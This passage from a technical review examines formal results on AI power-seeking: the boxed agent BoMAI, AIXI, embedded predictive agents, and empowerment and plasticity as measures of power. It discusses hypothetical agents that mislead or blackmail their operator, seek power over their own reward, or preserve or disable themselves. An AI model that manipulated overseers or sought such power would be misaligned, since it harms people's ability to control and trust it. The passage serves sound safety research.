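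The learning results require that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are on the agent's lists, and that the agent's initial uncertainty is finite. The safety result also depends on the paper's "space requirements assumption", which is that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model does. With a small enough β, the agent eventually stops using models that need more memory than the true one, and its remaining models become accurate. These models must then be benign by the assumption.

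The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the argument about outside power relies on a room that lets no information out. The evidence for the space requirements assumption is weak. Cohen and colleagues found that, among reinforcement learning programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This does not show that every accurate model of the wrong kind needs extra memory.

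BoMAI needs no list of states, since its models may depend on the whole history. But the definition of a benign model refers to features of the real world, which the paper assumes has a well-defined set of states. Both this definition and Everitt and Hutter's definition of misalignment use states to describe what the agent does to the world.

The guarantee applies only in the limit. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should learn early, with the mentor's help, that an open door means no more reward. They expect it to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to form elaborate plans there.

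BoMAI might also give the operator convincing but wrong answers, because it is rewarded for persuading the operator rather than for being right. Cohen and colleagues think people can correct this by trial and error. They take blackmail more seriously, but point out that the agent could carry out a threat only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing. The agent also needs far too much computation to run, since its lists include models of the entire world.

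Unlike BoMAI, AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power to control its own reward, according to both the original BoMAI paper and its later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). Both versions draw this conclusion directly from the aim of maximising reward and do not prove it as a theorem. Their theorems show that one carefully designed agent, BoMAI, lacks a reason to seek power, but they do not show that other universal agents have one.

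### Agents that predict their own actions

BoMAI and AIXI both treat their own policies as separate from the world they model. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead assign probabilities to "universes", each of which describes the agent's policy and its environment together. Such an agent predicts its own next action as well as its next percept, and it treats each action it considers as evidence about which universe it is in. Lewandowski and colleagues also place an agent inside its world, but to limit its memory.

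The difference appears when an agent meets a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, each might get a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as separate from the copy's will defect, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the copy does. An embedded agent might be 90 percent sure that the copy will choose as it does. Cooperating then has an expected reward of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and defecting has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so it cooperates. With these rewards, it cooperates whenever it is more than about 71 percent sure.

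*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that if the true universe is among the candidates, the agents learn to predict one another correctly. Their policies then approach a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to itself. The paper also proves that universal priors always link an agent's policy to its environment, because a universe in which the two share part of their structure has a shorter program. To make the agents' beliefs about one another consistent, the paper assumes they all have access to the same oracle, which no computer could provide.

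The paper lists no result about survival or power among its contributions, and one of its theorems suggests that such a result would need restrictions on the prior. For any deterministic policy and any environment, there are beliefs under which an embedded agent's best response is to follow exactly that policy, whether the policy guards the agent's program or erases it. Embedding makes the problem of dogmatic priors worse because the agent can treat deviating itself as evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward.

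Since a universe includes the laws by which the agent itself changes, the framework could in principle describe the agent being damaged or having its goal rewritten. The paper leaves open how an embedded agent could safely modify its own decision algorithm or goals while remaining aligned with its earlier goals.

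## Can an agent's power be measured without states?

Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, averages how well an agent could do from a given state over many reward functions. Empowerment, an older measure, requires no rewards or goals. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect its later observations. A history contains only actions and observations, so empowerment is a natural candidate for measuring power without states.

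### Influence in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, with actions going in and observations coming out. Information theory measures uncertainty, or entropy, in bits. A screen that is equally likely to be red or blue has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between an action A and an observation O is the amount by which knowing the action reduces the uncertainty about the observation:

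I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

Here H(O) is the entropy of the observation, and H(O | A) is the entropy that remains once the action is known. Suppose an agent has a red and a blue button and presses each half the time.

| What the screen does | Uncertainty once the press is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always shows the colour pressed | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Shows the other colour 10 percent of the time | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
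| Ignores the buttons and shows a random colour | 1 bit | 0 bits |

An agent that always presses red conveys no information, even through a perfect screen, because its press was certain beforehand. Empowerment is therefore defined as the channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could give. In the three cases above, pressing each button half the time achieves it. *Empowerment* (2013) points out that the agent does not act with the probabilities that achieve the capacity, which are used only to measure what its situation allows.

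The original definition of empowerment starts from a given state of the world and takes the largest mutual information between n actions, which the agent fixes in advance, and the state or sensor reading that follows them. An agent that can bring about any of N distinguishable outcomes at will has an empowerment of log₂ N bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives this figure for perfect control. In the box with an off switch, the agent has 1 bit after pressing "continue", because it can then choose between two last screens, and 0 bits after pressing "stop".

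Most agents react to what they see instead of fixing their actions in advance, and mutual information cannot distinguish reacting from influencing. Suppose a screen shows a random colour at each of ten steps, and the agent always presses the colour it saw last. Its ten presses and the ten colours share 9 bits of information, although the buttons do nothing. In 2011 Philippe Capdepuy therefore replaced mutual information with directed information, which James Massey had introduced in 1990:

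I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the steps i. Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations gave. For the copying agent, every term is zero, and all 9 bits flow from observations to actions.

### Empowerment and plasticity

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, built both directions of flow into the history-based formalism. They assume only an interface, an agent and an environment. Their two definitions are

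empowerment(Λ, e) = max I(A → O), over the agents in a set Λ

plasticity(λ, E) = max I(O → A), over the environments in a set E

where e is a single environment and λ a single agent. Plasticity is thus the influence of observations on actions. Both definitions also work for any chosen stretch of actions and any chosen stretch of observations. Abel and colleagues generalised directed information for this purpose, so that one can measure an agent in the middle of its life. The generalised version conditions on what happened before the first stretch began, because an early event might otherwise influence both stretches and look like an influence of one on the other.

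In this formalism, swapping the names of actions and observations turns an agent into an environment, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker and each one's actions are the other's observations, Alice's empowerment, or influence on Bob, equals Bob's plasticity, or openness to Alice's influence. If an environment's observations don't depend on actions, every agent in it has zero empowerment, however capable the agent is.

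An agent whose actions depend only on its own earlier actions has zero plasticity. The best agent on the two-lever machine is like this because it alternates levers whatever the machine pays. Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. By that standard, the best player is not an agent, though it still counts as a continual learner relative to the basis of "always left" and "always right".

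Plasticity is also zero in every deterministic environment, because the agent's own actions determine everything it sees. By symmetry, a deterministic agent has zero empowerment if Λ contains only that agent. Its earlier observations determine its next action, so the action adds no information beyond them. AIXI always takes the action with the highest value, so it would have zero empowerment if Λ contained only AIXI, however much its actions affected the environment. For empowerment to measure what an agent could do, Λ must contain many possible agents.

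When Λ contains all agents, one can compare two situations without a list of states by restarting the measurement after each history. In the box with an off switch, the empowerment over the two remaining presses, measured on the whole sequence of screens, is 2 bits after "continue" and 0 bits after "stop".

### Why influence and openness compete

For one agent in one environment, over the same n steps, the two quantities share a limit:

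empowerment + plasticity ≤ n · log₂ min(|A|, |O|)

where |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the number of the first step from that of the last, which counts one step too few. For a single step it would give a limit of 0, although a perfectly controlled screen carries 1 bit.)

The proof uses a conservation law. The information that flows from actions to observations, plus the information that flows back, equals the total information the two sequences share. This total can't exceed the entropy of either sequence. If one flow equals the total, the other must be zero.

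Abel and colleagues illustrate the result with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. A coin toss decides whether the light is on in the leftmost room, the lever decides in the rightmost room, and the rooms between mix the two. Suppose that in one room the lever decides 80 percent of the time and a fair coin decides the rest. The light then matches the mouse's choice 90 percent of the time. A mouse that uses all the available influence has 0.53 bits of empowerment per step, which leaves at most 0.47 bits for plasticity. If the coin's bias drifts over time, a mouse that stays in the rightmost room cannot detect the change.

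The theorem allows powerful agents to keep learning. It compares flows over the same steps, so an agent can alternate between periods of learning and periods of control, and an agent far below the limit can increase both. Plasticity measures learning only by its effect on behaviour, so a robot with two actions and a camera could store a great deal about the world while its plasticity stayed at or below 1 bit per step. Conversely, the copying agent is highly plastic but learns nothing. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) therefore recommends reporting plasticity together with a direct sign of learning, such as how much the agent's parameters change.

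### Maximising plasticity brings the states back

Directed information over a long interaction is hard to maximise directly. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, break the problem into single steps, as dynamic programming does for reward:

V*(s, a) = max E[ log( π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a) ) + γV*(s′, a′) ]

Here s and a are the previous state and action, s′ is the state the agent now sees, and a′ is its next action. The policy π may use s, a and s′ to choose a′, and q is the probability of a′ before the agent sees s′. The logarithm is large when seeing s′ makes a′ much more likely. The maximum is over policies.

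They prove that the equation has exactly one solution and that repeated updating finds it, because each update shrinks the distance between any two candidate solutions by at least the factor γ. They also prove that a deterministic policy is always among the best. Four actions and ten possible next states still give more than a million deterministic choices to compare for each previous state and action, so they use a form of dynamic programming that discards inferior combinations early.

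In one test, an agent that maximised plasticity could enter either a room where every action moved it to a random square or a room where it could move freely. It chose the random room. In the other room, the previous state and action already determine the next state, so observing the next state gives no plasticity. An agent that maximises plasticity is therefore drawn to noise, even when it can learn nothing from it.

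In a smaller test with two states, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment, as expected from a deterministic policy. Lucas and Precup also found that policies with the same value in their equation could differ in total plasticity, so the equation doesn't exactly maximise plasticity as originally defined.

This method of maximising plasticity assumes a finite MDP whose states the agent can see and whose transition probabilities it knows, even though the definition of plasticity needs no states.

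### Does AIXI maximise empowerment?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) claims a direct link between universal agents and empowerment. It starts from Self-AIXI, an agent introduced by Elliot Catt and colleagues in 2023. AIXI searches through all its possible future actions, whereas Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions. Self-AIXI has the usual mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture, ζ, over policies it might be following. After each of its own actions, it updates the weights in ζ by Bayes' rule. To choose an action, it calculates the value of taking each one now and then behaving as ζ predicts.

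Suppose Self-AIXI has an accurate model of the two-lever machine but predicts that it will always pull right. With γ = ½, always pulling right has value 1.0. Pulling left once and then always right has value 0.9 + ½ × 1.0 = 1.4, so it pulls left. This changes its predictions of its own actions, and it can then improve on the new behaviour. By repeating this, it can approach AIXI's policy without a full search.

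Self-AIXI's convergence to AIXI requires its own policy to be among those in ζ, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) meets this condition with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that AIQI also needs. *A Model-Free Universal AI* criticises the original proof for its strong extra assumptions, and proves without them that a version of Self-AIXI with random exploration can be made as close to optimal as the designer likes.

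Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI's objective, with a weight λ. The term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly ζ predicts the optimal policy π*:

D(π* ‖ ζ) = Σ π*(a | h) · ln( π*(a | h) / ζ(a | h) )

The sum runs over actions, and D is zero when the two policies agree. The abstract calls this term an established part of Self-AIXI, but the main text says the original agent has λ = 0, which removes the term.

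Hayashi and Takahashi then reinterpret the term using variational empowerment, an approximation for cases where the channel capacity is too hard to compute. A program learns to guess the agent's actions from their outcome. The mutual information minus a penalty for the program's errors is a lower bound on empowerment. They use ζ as the guessing program and π* as the correct answer, so the penalty becomes the divergence D summed over the coming steps. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π*, the penalty shrinks to zero, and variational empowerment rises to the mutual information. They conclude that AIXI maximises empowerment.

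Even if one accepts every step, the result shows only that the approximation becomes exact, and the agent need not move to a situation where it has more influence. Suppose the box with an off switch gives a reward whenever the screen is dark. The best policy is to press "stop", which leaves the agent with zero bits of empowerment. Self-AIXI can learn to predict this policy perfectly, and its variational empowerment then equals its true empowerment.

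Another problem is that the derivation measures the information between the agent's actions and the resulting history, which in this formalism includes those actions. Taken literally, this gives 2 bits for two presses of red or blue even when the box is dead. The sign of the added term is also inconsistent, because the appendix makes λ positive in one passage and negative in another. When λ is positive, the term subtracts 0.59λ from the score of an action that π* takes with probability 0.9 and ζ predicts with probability 0.5, although it should draw the agent towards π*.

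Hayashi and Takahashi interpret this result as power-seeking, but they don't prove that AIXI prefers situations with more options. They describe an agent that chooses between a region where it has many options and one where it has few, with the same short-term reward in both. They write that an agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, but one that seeks empowerment prefers the first region. This is true of an agent whose designers reward it for empowerment, but AIXI receives no such reward. In their conclusion, they call the results "primarily conceptual".

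### When measures of power disagree

Empowerment and POWER can rank two situations in opposite orders. Suppose one room has two exits, each of which always leads to its own final state. A second room has four exits, and the agent reaches the final state it chose with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. The rewards of the final states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

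| Room | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Two reliable exits | 1.00 bit | 0.67 |
| Four unreliable exits | 0.64 bits | 0.68 |

Empowerment is lower in the second room because its unreliable exits make it hard to tell from the final state which exit the agent chose. But the best of four rewards averages 0.8, compared with 0.67 for the best of two, and this gain slightly outweighs the loss from ending up in the wrong place.

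Empowerment also counts influence over things that are irrelevant to a person's goals. A panel that opens or closes a door gives 1 bit of empowerment, while a panel that displays any of 1,024 decorative patterns gives 10, even if everyone who uses them cares only about the door. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment can prefer an interface like the second panel.

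They compare empowerment with a third measure, Heitzig and Potham's, which combines the probabilities that a person would achieve each of a list of possible goals. A high score on this measure guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but a person can have high empowerment and still score low. For example, if someone swaps the wires behind the "open" and "close" buttons and people go on pressing them as before, the buttons still carry as much information, but people no longer get what they want. In simulations of random environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. These comparisons use games with a finite set of states, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let goals depend on the whole path through those states.

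Defining empowerment on histories removes the need to choose states but makes the choice of observations matter more. A dead box with a display that shows the last button pressed gives 2 bits of empowerment, as much as a working box without the display. Ring and Orseau's delusion box could likewise raise an agent's empowerment to the maximum without giving it more influence on the world.

### From a measure to an incentive

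A measure of power scores situations, so proving that agents seek power also requires showing that their goals lead them to choose situations with high scores. Even POWER needs this separate proof, because the action that leads to less POWER can be best for most reward functions.

In one special case, empowerment does supply the number that such a proof needs. Suppose the environment is deterministic, the agent knows it, and the interaction has a last step. An agent with an empowerment of E bits over the whole sequence of observations can produce 2^E different sequences. If shutting down allows only one, Turner's counting argument implies that staying in operation is at least as good for at least

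2^E / (2^E + 1)

of the relabelled versions of any observation-history goal. For the box with an off switch, E is 2 and the share is 4/5. For Turner's world of 10,000 pixels, E is about 651. But the conclusion still comes from counting goals, and all the objections to that counting apply. Once chance plays a part, a comparison of bits no longer provides the symmetry between outcomes that Turner's argument requires.

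A search of arXiv found no theorem on power-seeking or self-preservation in the formalism of continual reinforcement learning, though one may exist elsewhere. The results it found cover only finite decision trees and MDPs with finitely many states. The four papers with power-seeking theorems that Tarsney lists, from 2016 to 2023, do not contain such a theorem either. Abel and colleagues suggest future research on the connection between the limits of learning, the design of safe agents and the balance of plasticity and empowerment.

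A weak result about shutdown follows from the definition of a continual problem, in which no best agent ever settles on one member of the basis. If all agents are available, the best agents in a continual problem never reach a situation where their actions no longer affect their reward, as after a permanent shutdown. If one did, an otherwise identical agent that followed a single member of the basis from then on would do equally well. That agent would also be a best agent, and it would have settled, so the problem would not be continual.

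This result follows from the definition of a continual problem, so it doesn't prove that the best agents always preserve themselves. Suppose the two-lever machine had an off switch that stopped the levers from working and paid a coin immediately and at every later step. With γ = ½, pressing it would be worth 2, compared with about 1.53 for alternating. The best agents would therefore switch the machine off at once, and the problem would no longer count as continual.
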